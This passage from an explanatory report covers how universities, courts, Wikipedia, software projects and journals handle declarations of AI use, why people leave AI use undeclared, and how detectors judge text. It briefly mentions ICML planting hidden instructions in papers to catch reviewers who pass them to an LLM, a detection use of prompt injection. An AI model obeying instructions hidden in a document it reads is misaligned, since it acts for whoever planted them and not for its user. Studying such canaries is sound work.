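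The signed declaration probably matters less in these cases than Acurio suggests in telling students that it is "the lever". Hochschule Stralsund (2026), in guidance that cites both judgments, says that unauthorised AI use falls under the general definition of deception because it misrepresents the work as independent, so a student who had signed nothing would still have broken that rule.

A signed declaration affects the penalty. Düsseldorf's guidance lists undeclared use of AI among the offences that courts have accepted as grounds for failing a piece of work. It separately lists severe cases in which students can lose the right to take further exams, including deception accompanied by a written declaration of independent work. Students normally sign such a declaration with a thesis, so an undeclared AI-written paragraph in a thesis could fall into either list. The university then has to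 choose a proportionate penalty, and the signature gives it grounds for the harsher one.

### Stronger and weaker proof

A court in Berlin upheld a failing grade for a bachelor's thesis without using prima facie proof. JusPol's *KI in der Abschlussarbeit vor Gericht, zweiter Akt* (2026) describes the case. JusPol, which tutors police students, discloses that it wrote the post with the help of AI, so the details deserve some caution. The business and insurance student said he had written the thesis alone and pointed to software that had classed it as human-written. The examiners had found mistakes that a German author working from German sources would be unlikely to make. Where the source had *Milliarden* (billions), the thesis had *Billionen* (trillions), as if someone had translated the figure into English and back. The thesis also rendered the English "to compromise" as *kompromittieren*,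 which means to embarrass or expose someone, when the context called for "impair".

The judges required enough certainty for practical life, not absolute certainty, and found that the university had met that standard. They also held that a university needs no specific ban on AI, because Berlin's higher education law already requires students to work independently and the signed declaration only emphasises that duty. The translation errors are good evidence that software handled those passages. They are weaker evidence about who wrote the rest, though the student had also plagiarised and had already failed an earlier thesis for attempted deception.

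Accusations based on less evidence can be overturned. In early 2026 a New York judge ruled for a first-year student whom Adelphi University had punished over a history essay flagged by a detector. The judge found no valid basis for the university's decision and ordered it to clear the student's record. The student had consistently denied using AI, but the university gave the denial no weight, and a signed declaration would have been no more useful.

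The Guardian's *Revealed*, a June 2025 report on cheating at British universities, quotes the psychologist Peter Scarfe of the University of Reading saying that AI use is "near impossible to prove", whatever a detector's result. The German cases suggest that it is very hard to prove from the style of a text alone, but universities and schools have succeeded when they also had an oral exam, work done in class, or a mistake that people rarely make. Henner Gimpel, a professor at the University of Hohenheim, has published an anonymised report on a master's thesis to show colleagues how to argue such a case, but in *Masterarbeitsgutachten* he offers it only as inspiration and warns that lawyers have not approved it. A student who uses AI, corrects its mistakes and learns the material well enough to discuss it will probably leave an examiner with no evidence to report.

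### Changing the exam instead of the form

Three researchers in Australia, Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu, argued in 2025 that universities had mostly changed what they tell students and left the assessments alone. A declaration, a statement of permitted uses and a traffic-light scale from "no AI" to "full AI" all depend on students choosing to comply. Supervision limits what students can do, so even a student willing to sign a false declaration has to write the essay themselves in an exam hall without devices.

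Oral questioning doesn't stop a student from generating a thesis with AI, but the student must still learn enough to defend it, and so acquires part of what the thesis was meant to demonstrate. Questioning doesn't show that the student can write. Staged work, in which students discuss plans and drafts with a supervisor, gives the university more to compare, so it can combine observations that would each be weak evidence alone. In one of Düsseldorf's examples, a student shows glaring gaps in these conversations, hands in a suspiciously good thesis, and then cannot answer basic questions about it.

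Some evidence suggests that students change their habits when they expect questions later. *Trained to stop learning*, Wonkhe's account of research with students, reports that knowing they would have to demonstrate their understanding seemed to change behaviour more reliably than any policy. Those students described using AI to test themselves, produce counter-arguments and check their reasoning. These are students' own accounts, and courses with oral exams may differ from other courses in many ways, so the research cannot establish that the exams caused the difference. It is consistent with the weak record of declarations. Wonkhe also found that the students most likely to say AI helped them produce work without learning were the most likely to ask for assessments where that would be impossible.

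Supervision has limits too. Düsseldorf's list of severe offences includes using a mobile phone in an exam and sending someone else to sit it. But an invigilator can see a phone or check an identity card, and nobody has to infer from a finished text how it was written.

### How far schools and universities have moved

Reforms in England in the 2010s, before ChatGPT existed, removed coursework from most GCSEs and reduced it in many A levels, largely because of worries about fairness and outside help. Coursework remains in subjects such as A-level history and English literature, but it usually counts for a fifth of the marks, which limits how much a pupil can gain from a false declaration.

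Universities have more left to do. Times Higher Education reports that some have returned to in-person exams, but Newton found in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared, that almost all students in the survey were often assessed by vulnerable methods. The University of Sydney has gone further than most. Since 2025 it has divided assessments into secure ones, taken under supervision, and open ones, in which students may use AI. Many German universities already hold an oral defence of the thesis, which examiners now also use to check who wrote it. Radcke recommends adding an oral part to term papers as well, and says that Potsdam plans to change its examination rules. Brandstädter reported in October 2026 that only a few German universities had clear rules for language models.

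Staff time is one reason for the slow pace. A 20-minute oral exam for each of 200 students takes about 67 hours. With two examiners in the room, that is 133 hours of staff time, or more than three working weeks for one course, not counting the time to write up the notes a university needs if a student sues. If the students also write an essay, staff still have to mark it. *The perfect storm*, a report on assessment in British higher education, treats AI as one of several pressures on universities with strained resources. Scarfe told the Guardian that moving every assessment in person would be "unfeasible".

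The change would also disadvantage some students more than others. People who stammer, have severe anxiety or need extra time may show less of what they know in an exam hall or an interview, and universities would have to make more individual arrangements for them. Students working in a second language would notice the change most. In the Edinburgh Napier survey, 32% of non-native English speakers used AI daily and another 34% weekly. Some of that help only makes their English clearer, and they would lose it in a supervised exam even if they knew the subject very well.

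Supervised exams also test fewer skills. In a three-hour exam, a student can't do months of archival research, or plan an experiment and revise it after the first one fails. Radcke expects that supervised exams without aids would greatly reduce the risk of cheating but might push out assessments of practical competence. Sydney's division avoids some of this loss, because students can still take on long projects in the open assessments while the supervised ones establish what they can do alone. The declaration on an open project then only has to record how the student used AI, and an untruthful one gives the student less of an advantage.

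## How do Wikipedia and other volunteer projects handle AI-written contributions?

English Wikipedia's volunteers banned LLM-written articles in March 2026, but they don't ask contributors to sign a statement that they wrote the text themselves. They check whether the sources support the text, and they can remove a passage without proving who or what wrote it. Many free-software projects do ask for a signature, though it mostly concerns the contributor's legal right to submit the code.

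### What a promise is worth on a wiki

Wikipedia can't make its contributors write under supervision, as a university can with students in an exam hall, or fine them, as a judge can with lawyers. They are volunteers with no contract and no licence or degree at stake, and many use pseudonyms. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, quotes an influential editor, Barkeep49, who prefers not to give his real name.

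The main penalty for misusing AI on Wikipedia is losing the right to edit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026), people who repeatedly misuse AI risk a temporary block and then a permanent ban, which they can appeal. A new editor who is banned loses only a username, but an editor with twenty years of work would lose a reputation. The longtime editor's promise is therefore more credible, and colleagues can judge how much more by reading the account's public record.

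Anyone can also look up which account added a sentence to Wikipedia and when, and restore the earlier version. A journal that suspects a false declaration has to investigate and may have to retract the paper, whereas a Wikipedia editor who doubts a paragraph can remove it and leave the person who added it to defend it. It therefore matters much less whether that person told the truth about how they wrote it.

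Checking a paragraph still takes time, and AI has made it harder to know which ones need checking. Editors used to judge newcomers partly by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject. Sage Ross, a longtime editor who works for Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university students write for Wikipedia, said in its *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) that AI "breaks down those signals". He added that people promoting a product or a cause no longer have to work hard to imitate the site's neutral tone.

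### From a label to a ban

After ChatGPT appeared, Wikipedia's editors discussed a ban but decided in 2023 that it would be too harsh, given how much time AI could save them. Wikipedia's information page on large language models instead advises contributors to name any LLM they used to generate or modify text in the edit summary, the short note that goes with each change. This disclosure claim is the closest thing the site has to a declaration of AI use. But the page is not a policy or guideline, and compulsory disclosure is still only an idea in an essay.

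Wikipedia's first enforceable rule dates from August 2025. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, but administrators can now skip it for pages that are obviously machine-made and that nobody has checked. Typical signs are leftover chatbot phrases such as "Up to my last training update". Anyone who had read the page before posting it would have removed these, so the rule catches carelessness more than AI use. According to the information page, the criteria are fairly technical and seldom apply.

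In November 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a short guideline against using LLMs to write new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not prohibit pasting AI-written paragraphs into existing articles, and Adair reports that many editors regarded it as a placeholder.

Wikipedia's present ban dates from 20 March 2026. Its guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. According to the Australian technology magazine Information Age, the vote was 40 to 2, a small turnout for a site that thousands of people edit every day.

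The first exception lets editors ask an LLM to suggest changes to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the LLM adds no content. Adair quotes wording that allows "refinements", while Information Age quotes a version that allows only "basic copyedits". The information page takes the narrow view, allowing an LLM to correct spelling, punctuation and simple formatting, and occasionally to remove a redundant phrase or split a long sentence. Anything that needs real rephrasing counts as rewriting. A student who drafted her own essay and accepted most of ChatGPT's improvements to her English would break this rule if she did the same with a Wikipedia article.

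The other exception covers translation from another language's Wikipedia. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, the editor must know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate, must remove anything the LLM invented, and must check the original article's sources. An LLM may have chosen every English word, and the editor only has to have checked the translation competently, which amounts to a responsibility claim.

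### The case for the ban and the case against

Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Earlier that month, a suspected bot named TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited other pages. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes the complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed" by disputes over LLMs. Alex Lum, an Australian administrator, worried that errors could spread, because search engines and chatbots draw on Wikipedia and could repeat what another chatbot had made up.

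These practical arguments would be somewhat weaker if LLMs became reliable, but Barkeep49's argument would not. He said it is important to Wikipedians that people write their content, and he hopes readers will come to see the advantages of that too.

The best argument against the ban is the article "Artwork title", which the editor Richard Knipel started from a ChatGPT draft in December 2022 and which still exists. So people can turn an LLM's draft into an acceptable article, but the guideline now forbids starting from one. Knipel was among the longtime editors who warned in 2023 against a reflexive resistance to change. Supporters of the ban can reply that one surviving article is weak evidence about the many drafts that nobody repaired.

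According to an administrator cited in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), editors had agreed that something had to change but rejected each earlier proposal as too vague or too rigid. David Lovett, a veteran editor, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the new rule but didn't think it was strict enough.

German Wikipedia had already gone further in February, when almost two-thirds of voters backed what heise calls a comprehensive ban. The vote was much closer than the English one. Heise lists exceptions for machine translation, finding errors with AI, and research. None clearly lets an LLM suggest new wording for an editor's own sentences, as the English exception does.

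### Testing the text instead of the writer

Under the English guideline, editors need more evidence than writing style before they penalise anyone, because some people write like an LLM. They should consider whether the text complies with the site's content policies and look at the person's recent edits. Lum pointed out that many volunteers treat em dashes as proof of AI, although Wikipedia's house style uses them. He finds other traces more convincing, such as a link to ChatGPT in place of a link to another article.

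Wikipedia editors can also check a page's history, a record that someone marking a student's essay doesn't have. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, a manual by volunteers who look for AI text, tells editors to find the edit that first added a suspicious passage. If that edit dates from before 2023, an LLM almost certainly didn't write the passage. The manual warns that suspicious passages turn out to be this old startlingly often.

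The main test on Wikipedia is whether the sources support the text. The verifiability policy requires that readers can find each claim in the source cited for it, and an editor can check this without knowing anything about the writer. LLM-written text often fails this test. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education's review of 2025, reports that the AI detector Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles from Wiki Education's programmes, and that more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification.

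According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), when Pangram flags a participant's text, staff remove it from the live article, if it was there, and ask the writer to quote the source paragraph behind each claim. The text may go back only if the writer can do that. The outcome doesn't depend on the writer's word about whether a chatbot was involved. An honest student can clear a flagged paragraph in an afternoon, whereas the Adelphi University student accused over a history essay needed a judge's ruling.

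This procedure is more lenient than the information page, which treats LLM text as unfit by default. When editors are certain or nearly certain that an LLM wrote something, they may remove it without looking for a particular mistake, and whoever wants it back must show that it complies. Even then, other editors may dispute it. Very often editors can't be certain, but the page says they can be when someone who has created many articles says, when asked, that AI wrote them.

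An editor's statement about whether they used an LLM therefore matters mainly when it counts against them. Admitting it gives colleagues a reason to delete everything at once, but if the editor denies it, colleagues still have to check each claim. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's article and labels it honestly, as the information page advises, is reporting their own breach of the ban.

Discussions between editors are different because Wikipedia's volunteers settle disputes by argument, and a comment is useful only if it represents what some person thinks. Adding citations therefore doesn't make a generated comment acceptable. Editors may strike out or hide a comment that an LLM obviously wrote, and may block someone who keeps posting them. People with limited English may still use an LLM to check their grammar or translate a word.

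### How much AI text Wikipedia contains

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two detectors on pages created in August 2024. With thresholds set to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, the detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles. False alarms could account for at most about a fifth of those. The shares were lower in German, French and Italian, so the German edition's stricter rule was not a response to a larger problem, at least as of 2024.

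*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the impact of LLMs on articles at about 1% in certain categories. The two estimates are compatible if most AI text is in new pages, since most of Wikipedia is older than ChatGPT.

The most recent figures cover only Wiki Education's students. The share of their text that Pangram flagged peaked in spring 2025 and has since fallen to just above 10%. Wiki Education credits its own training and warnings, which began that autumn. That explanation is plausible, but Wiki Education also says it has no good way to count the AI text Pangram misses, so some students may have learned to disguise AI text. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises, not live articles. These figures don't isolate the effect of the March ban.

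AI-generated material also gets into Wikipedia through cited sources. Next, a French technology news site, has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reported in November that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 of them. An editor who summarises one of these sites in good faith and in her own words can truthfully say that she wrote the passage, but it may still repeat something a chatbot made up. Similarly, some students had text flagged because they were editing articles that already contained AI writing.

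Most of the burden of AI-written contributions falls on the people who clean them up. Wiki Education's review of 2025 found that repairing AI-written articles took its staff far longer than writing them from scratch would have. The volunteers' manual describes a long routine of finding the original edit, checking that each reference exists and supports the article's claims, cutting whatever fails, warning the writer, and nominating the page for deletion if little is left.

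Software now does a little of this work. A filter has logged edits that may contain AI text since December 2025, and another has looked for AI-supplied citations since September 2026. Since late September, the site's visual editor has also shown a warning to anyone who pastes text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata. The warning appears just before the act, when honesty oaths worked slightly better in Zickfeld and colleagues' tax game. The warning won't stop anyone who retypes the text or removes the metadata.

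### Signing for code

In the forum thread *Can we ban AI for creating Wiki pages?*, a member proposed a labelling rule for the wiki of OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers. Under the draft policy, contributors could publish AI-written text if they checked it, took responsibility for its accuracy and put "[AI-Generated]" in their edit comment. Administrators could remove text that broke the rules and close the accounts of repeat offenders. The member admitted adapting the draft from ChatGPT's summary of Wikipedia's policy. The Wikipedia page was only a proposal, and English Wikipedia later adopted a much stricter policy.

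Programmers have a longer tradition of signing for what they contribute. Everyone who submits a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, does so under a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin. The project introduced it in 2004, a year after the software company SCO sued IBM, alleging that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux. By adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address, contributors certify that the change was "created in whole or in part by me", that it builds on work under a suitable open-source licence, or that they received it from someone who certified the same. Many other projects have adopted the same text.

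Despite its name, the certificate attests to a contributor's right to submit code, not to who wrote it, so people can truthfully sign for code that someone else wrote. An LLM makes that right harder to certify because it has learned from other people's code and can reproduce parts of it without mentioning the licence. A programmer who accepts its suggestion usually doesn't know whether it has done so.

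Two projects that use this certificate have reached opposite conclusions about AI-written contributions. In June 2025, QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, adopted a policy of declining any contribution known or suspected to include AI-generated content. Its maintainers reasoned that the legal status of an LLM's output is unsettled, so a contributor cannot honestly sign the certificate for it. People could still use AI for research or debugging if none of its output ended up in the code.

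The Linux kernel's developers accept AI-assisted code if a person reviews it, checks that it meets the licensing requirements and signs off to take full responsibility for it. An AI tool may not add a sign-off, because only a person can make that certification. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the tool.

QEMU's rule follows the wording of the certificate more closely than the kernel's does. A kernel contributor who signs for an LLM's code knows no more about where it came from than a QEMU contributor would, and has only agreed to answer for it. But a ban also depends on contributors admitting that they used an LLM, and a reviewer will find little in a ten-line patch to raise suspicion. If someone uses an LLM anyway and signs, QEMU is exposed to the legal risk it wanted to avoid and has no label to help find the code later. The kernel's developers will at least have labels from the contributors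 who follow their rule.

The signature on a patch matters more than a note in a Wikipedia edit summary. A reviewer can run the patch to see whether it works, much as a Wikipedia editor can check whether a source supports a sentence. But running the code doesn't show who owns it, so the project must rely mostly on the contributor's word.

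## Why do people leave AI use undeclared?

People leave AI use undeclared mostly because declaring it can hurt them, while staying silent rarely does. Experiments show that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, and few institutions check for undeclared use. Unclear rules and habit also matter, but neither explains why many people deny using AI when asked directly.

### Not knowing what counts

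Disclosure rules leave a lot to the writer's judgement, and two people can apply almost the same test and reach opposite answers. Avi Staiman, who runs a company that helps researchers publish, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, about an early-career researcher who doesn't report using AI for tasks he could have done himself. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reports that Justice Alan Diner of the Federal Court of Canada tells lawyers to ask whether AI is "doing something that I would have previously done myself", and to declare it if so. Under this test, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for the leading cases must say so even after checking that they all exist.

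Some writers may not notice that they used AI. Staiman points out that Microsoft's Copilot assistant is now part of the ordinary search, email and word-processing software at many universities.

Doubt about what counts doesn't have to stop people from declaring AI use, though. The 109 computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought AI editing rarely needs disclosure, yet thousands of authors at ICLR declared it.

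Students' answers also suggest that confusion is only part of the explanation. Adnin, Pandkar and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Student and Teacher Perspectives on Undisclosed Use of Generative AI*, surveyed 97 college students who used chatbots for their studies. Twenty were unsure whether they were allowed to, and 52 knew that they were. Only nine of the 97 always disclosed their use, so at least 43 of the 52 students with permission sometimes did not. Some of them may have had no duty to disclose it.

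But 61% of the students said they often or always rewrote chatbot text so that it wouldn't look AI-generated, so they presumably knew that someone would object to it. When the other 88 students were asked why they didn't always disclose their AI use, 54% said they feared being judged, 44% feared a penalty, and 37% felt that using AI was cheating.

### What a truthful yes costs

These fears have some basis. Disclosing AI use lowered trust in all 13 experiments in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which involved more than 5,000 people. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a report from Schilke and Reimann's university, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less for using AI. Trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread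 the text or that a person had reviewed the output. It also fell among participants who often used AI themselves, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use, but this makes disclosure the better choice only if exposure is fairly likely. Suppose disclosure reduces a client's trust in a designer by 20%. Exposure can reduce it by at most 100%, which is five times as much. A designer who cared only about the client's trust would therefore do better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure was below one in five.

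In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann studied why people who disclose AI use face a trust penalty. People who learned of the AI use thought that the work was done in a less typical way, that the person was less committed, and that the result was less authentic. If people object partly because AI use is unusual, the penalty should shrink as it becomes common, and Schilke and Reimann think it may. The other objections could last longer, since a teacher who leaves the grading to a chatbot may seem uncommitted even if many other teachers do the same.

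Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, got a result that is more encouraging for people who disclose. They took abstracts of machine learning papers from before ChatGPT's release and made two more versions of each, one that an LLM had edited and one that it had written from the full paper. They then asked 69 people who knew the field to rate them. About half of these readers knew which version they were reading, and the rest had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average trust scores were:

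| Version of the abstract | Readers who knew | Readers who had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| LLM-edited | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| LLM-written | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Readers who had to guess thought LLM involvement about equally likely in all three versions, so they also suspected authors who had written every word themselves. Labels helped most where a person had written or drafted the abstract. The study is small, though, and the difference between 0.83 and 0.78 is not statistically significant. The researchers also supplied the labels, so no author had to admit to using AI.

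These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Schilke and Reimann's participants judged a person while Akpinar's judged a text. Readers may also have made different assumptions about people who say nothing. Disclosure looks bad when readers assume that colleagues who say nothing worked unaided, but it does little harm when readers suspect those colleagues of using AI too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news readers, also found that only some disclosures lower trust and that the level of detail matters.

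Authors expect to be penalized for declaring AI use. Staiman, who says he has trained more than 30,000 researchers, reports that fear is the main reason they give for not declaring it. A paper passes through several editors and reviewers, and one who dislikes AI can be enough to get it rejected. Staiman also reports a surge in customers asking his company to remove the signs of AI from their texts. He earns money from this anxiety, so he is not a neutral witness. But according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026), the researchers He and Bu suggest the same explanation for the tiny disclosure rate they found.

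In the best evidence from real manuscripts, JAMA Network editors were more likely to reject those that declared AI use, but researchers who write weaker manuscripts may use AI more. Mohapatra and Pruthi mention another risk for people who write in a second language. Declaring help with translation reveals that the author is probably not a native English speaker, and some reviewers may hold that against them.

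### The odds of getting caught

A rule deters a person who cares only about consequences if

chance of getting caught × loss if caught > gain from breaking the rule

By the simplest estimates, ICML's hidden check caught between 3% and 7% of the reviewers' breaches. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain from a breach, the penalty has to be more than 14 times the gain at a 7% detection rate (1 ÷ 0.07), and more than 33 times at 3%.

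If an LLM saves a reviewer three hours on a review, the penalty must be worth more than 43 to 100 hours of the reviewer's time to deter its use. Having a paper rejected after months of work may well be that bad, so ICML's penalty was, in theory, large enough to deter many reviewers. But the chance of getting caught varied greatly between breaches. Reviewers who wrote the review themselves and then had an LLM polish the sentences ran almost no risk, because the hidden instructions were in the paper, which the LLM never saw. No realistic penalty can make up for a risk that low. Reviewers also had to guess their chance of getting caught, so their behavior depended on the risk they imagined.

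Penalties elsewhere are often much smaller. A Canadian lawyer with a 7% chance of receiving the $100 order in *Hussein v Canada* would have an expected loss of $7. The embarrassment of a public ruling is probably worse for a lawyer than losing the money. Journal authors risk even less, and Staiman says some omit a declaration because they know publishers don't check carefully.

Where a rule permits AI use as long as it is disclosed, authors who stay silent mainly avoid some paperwork and the penalty for admitting it. Halving that benefit would halve the expected punishment needed to deter them. For most journals, halving the benefit would be easier than catching twice as many people.

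This calculation leaves out conscience. In Zickfeld and colleagues' tax game, players could lie without any risk, but 69% of those who took no oath reported their income honestly. Most people dislike lying, and that dislike acts as a further loss even if no one catches them.

### Habit

People feel guilty about undeclared AI use only if they notice that they are hiding something. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may not think to declare it, just as they would not think to declare a web search, and Staiman thinks early adopters are close to that point. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers which suggests that people leave AI use undeclared partly because it now seems normal and partly because they have decided for themselves that it is appropriate. Some of the students who spoke to Adnin and colleagues justified not declaring their use by saying that a chatbot is much like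 Grammarly.

Declarations can become a habit too, like the paragraph that turned up in 95 ICLR submissions.

But people seldom hide what they consider unremarkable, and hiding AI use is common. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which over half of employees said they had hidden their AI use and presented its output as their own. Habit therefore explains undeclared grammar corrections better than it explains undeclared AI-written paragraphs.

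### Does signing make people more honest?

The best-known evidence that a signature's position matters turned out to rest partly on invented data. In a 2012 paper, Lisa Shu and four colleagues had 101 people solve puzzles for money and then claim their earnings and travel expenses on a tax form. One group signed at the top to declare that the form was correct and complete, another signed at the bottom after filling it in, and a control group signed nothing. People who signed at the top cheated less. A second experiment with 60 people gave a similar result. In the third, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings, which drivers have a reason to understate. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Governments around the world tried moving the signature to the top of their own forms.

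Kristal and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 1,235 people. The original had found a very large difference in claimed performance between signing at the top and at the bottom, about one standard deviation. The repeat found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. Their five other experiments, using dice or anagrams, found no effect either. They also noticed that the average odometer readings of the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed.

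In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that checks the data behind published research, showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance figures. Supposedly, as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as had driven 10,000 or 500, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. A random number generator would produce that pattern. Thousands of people had also apparently written down their mileage by hand without rounding it. Nobody can tell from the data who made them up. The journal retracted the paper that September.

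All of this concerns where people sign, and Kristal and colleagues said they had too little evidence to judge whether signing is better than not signing. Zickfeld and colleagues' tax game provides more evidence on that question, at least for promises made before reporting. The 953 players who took no oath reported 82.3% of their income on average, while those who took one of the 21 oaths reported 86.2%. The most effective oath raised the average to 89.7%, but 18.5% of the players who took it still cheated, compared with 31.3% of those who took no oath.

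That oath named the exact act, but its advantage over an ordinary promise is uncertain. Players who simply promised to "provide honest information in this study" reported 85.0%, and no other oath was clearly better than this one after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Retyping the best oath worked better than ticking a box beside it (92.4% compared with 86.9%), but there was almost no difference across all the oaths. An earlier paper, *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, also found a small effect across a series of experiments, and in one of them the oath increased dishonesty.

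*Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* is a study of people who do small paid tasks online. Workers who had sworn to tell the truth were much less likely to report ten heads from ten coin tosses, the biggest possible lie, but they were just as likely to shirk. Having ChatGPT write an essay resembles shirking more than lying, so a signature might make students a little more truthful about using AI without making them use it less.

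*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment closest to an AI declaration, in which some workers were asked not to use an LLM but did not sign anything. In July 2023, the researchers paid 720 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, to summarise medical abstracts. They randomly assigned the workers to nine groups of about 80. Some workers saw no instruction about LLMs, some saw a hint to use their own words, and some saw a direct request not to use an LLM. The researchers also made LLMs harder to use for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. They then estimated the share of workers in each group who had used an LLM, using a classifier trained on summaries from before ChatGPT and on LLM-written ones.

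| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Hint | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Across all nine groups, the direct request had a statistically significant effect and the hint did not. On its own, the request reduced estimated AI use by about an eighth, from 27.6% to 24.0%. Combined with an obstacle, it reduced estimated use by over 40%.

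After the task, the researchers asked the workers whether they had used ChatGPT. Where the researchers had added no obstacle, 15.8% of workers who had seen no instruction said yes, compared with only 3.0% of those who had seen the direct request. So the request cut admissions by about four-fifths, but it cut actual use by far less. The groups are small, and the pattern was much weaker where the researchers had added an obstacle. Still, 31 workers had pasted in leftovers from ChatGPT's web page or finished implausibly fast, so they had almost certainly used an LLM, and only 11 of them admitted it. Confusion about what counts as AI use can't explain the other 20, since the question was whether they had used ChatGPT.

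### What this means for the form

These results favour narrower questions. "Did AI write any sentence of the discussion section?" is easier to answer than "Did you use AI?", and harder to answer falsely by accident. Mohapatra and Pruthi take a step in this direction by proposing that authors be required to say whether they used AI to generate synthetic data, develop theory or propose hypotheses, while mentioning AI editing would be optional. Their sample statement also lists the important tasks for which the authors did *not* use AI, so they explicitly deny using it for those tasks instead of leaving them unmentioned. It also has space for them to explain how they checked the output. But authors may copy this ready-made paragraph as thoughtlessly as they copied the one at ICLR, and Mohapatra and Pruthi have not tested whether their wording produces more accurate answers.

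The Federal Court of Canada has tried to explain its rules more clearly. In November 2024 it posted videos in English and French in which judges went through examples. Lawyers must declare an AI translation, for instance, but not a grammar check. Almost a year later, the chief justice was still saying that very few lawyers declared AI use.

When a journal requires authors to say whether they used AI, those who want to hide it have to lie, which most people would rather not do. Yet compulsory questions brought few declarations at the JAMA Network and BMJ Group. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can make a compulsory policy work if the organisation enforces it. Deterrence reasoning also suggests that enforcement matters, but few journals enforce their policies.

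The remaining reason is that admitting AI use can count against the person who declares it. The Federal Court of Canada tried to remove this risk in May 2024, less than five months after introducing its declaration rule, by promising that judges would draw no adverse inference from a declaration. By November the court had received only two declarations. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence of the promise's effect, but the promise clearly did not persuade many people to declare.

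One reason may be that the court's promise doesn't bind opposing lawyers, who the court hopes will do most of the checking. Journals have more control over what happens to a declaration. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding declarations of language help from reviewers until the review is over, which would protect authors who write in a second language. Where an institution bans AI altogether, it can't make honest declarations safe, because anyone who declares AI use admits to breaking the rules. This may be why Veselovsky's workers admitted to using AI so much less after a direct request not to use it.

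A publisher could test these ideas fairly easily. A journal could randomly assign authors to two versions of its form, as ICML did with reviewers and its two policies. To detect a rise in declarations from 5% to 8%, it would need about 1,100 manuscripts for each version, and BMJ Group's journals receive that many in less than a month. Because assignment is random, authors in both groups should use AI about equally often, so most of the extra declarations would come from people who would otherwise have left their AI use undeclared.

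## Can a reader or a detector tell whether a declaration is true?

Readers and detectors can sometimes contradict the claim "I wrote this myself", but they judge only the finished text, so they can't confirm that a writer described their AI use accurately or checked the result. The best detectors now recognise most text that an LLM wrote from start to finish, and they almost never flag text that a person wrote unaided. They are much less reliable when an LLM has polished a person's draft, which is the kind of help that authors most often report.

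### How detectors and readers judge a text

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model can give each word a probability based on the words before it, and LLM text tends to contain more words that a model rates as likely. The detector averages a score over the whole text and flags the text if the average passes a threshold. Binoculars, a free detector of this type, compares how predictable the text is under two related models. These detectors don't need to be trained on examples of AI writing, but people also write predictable prose, especially in formulaic genres or in a second language.

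The commercial products Pangram and GPTZero are trained classifiers. Their developers collect large numbers of human texts, have LLMs write counterparts, and train a neural network to tell the two apart. The network can pick up many differences besides predictability, but it may do badly on writing unlike its training examples.

General-purpose LLMs have recently become good detectors too. In May 2026 critics mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text* that this became a sound method within months. They gave LLMs a single text, with no web access, and asked who had come up with the ideas and who had written the prose. On a sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, from November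 2026, got both right 91% of the time. Unlike Pangram, an LLM also explains its answer with quotations. The explanations often cite hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas.

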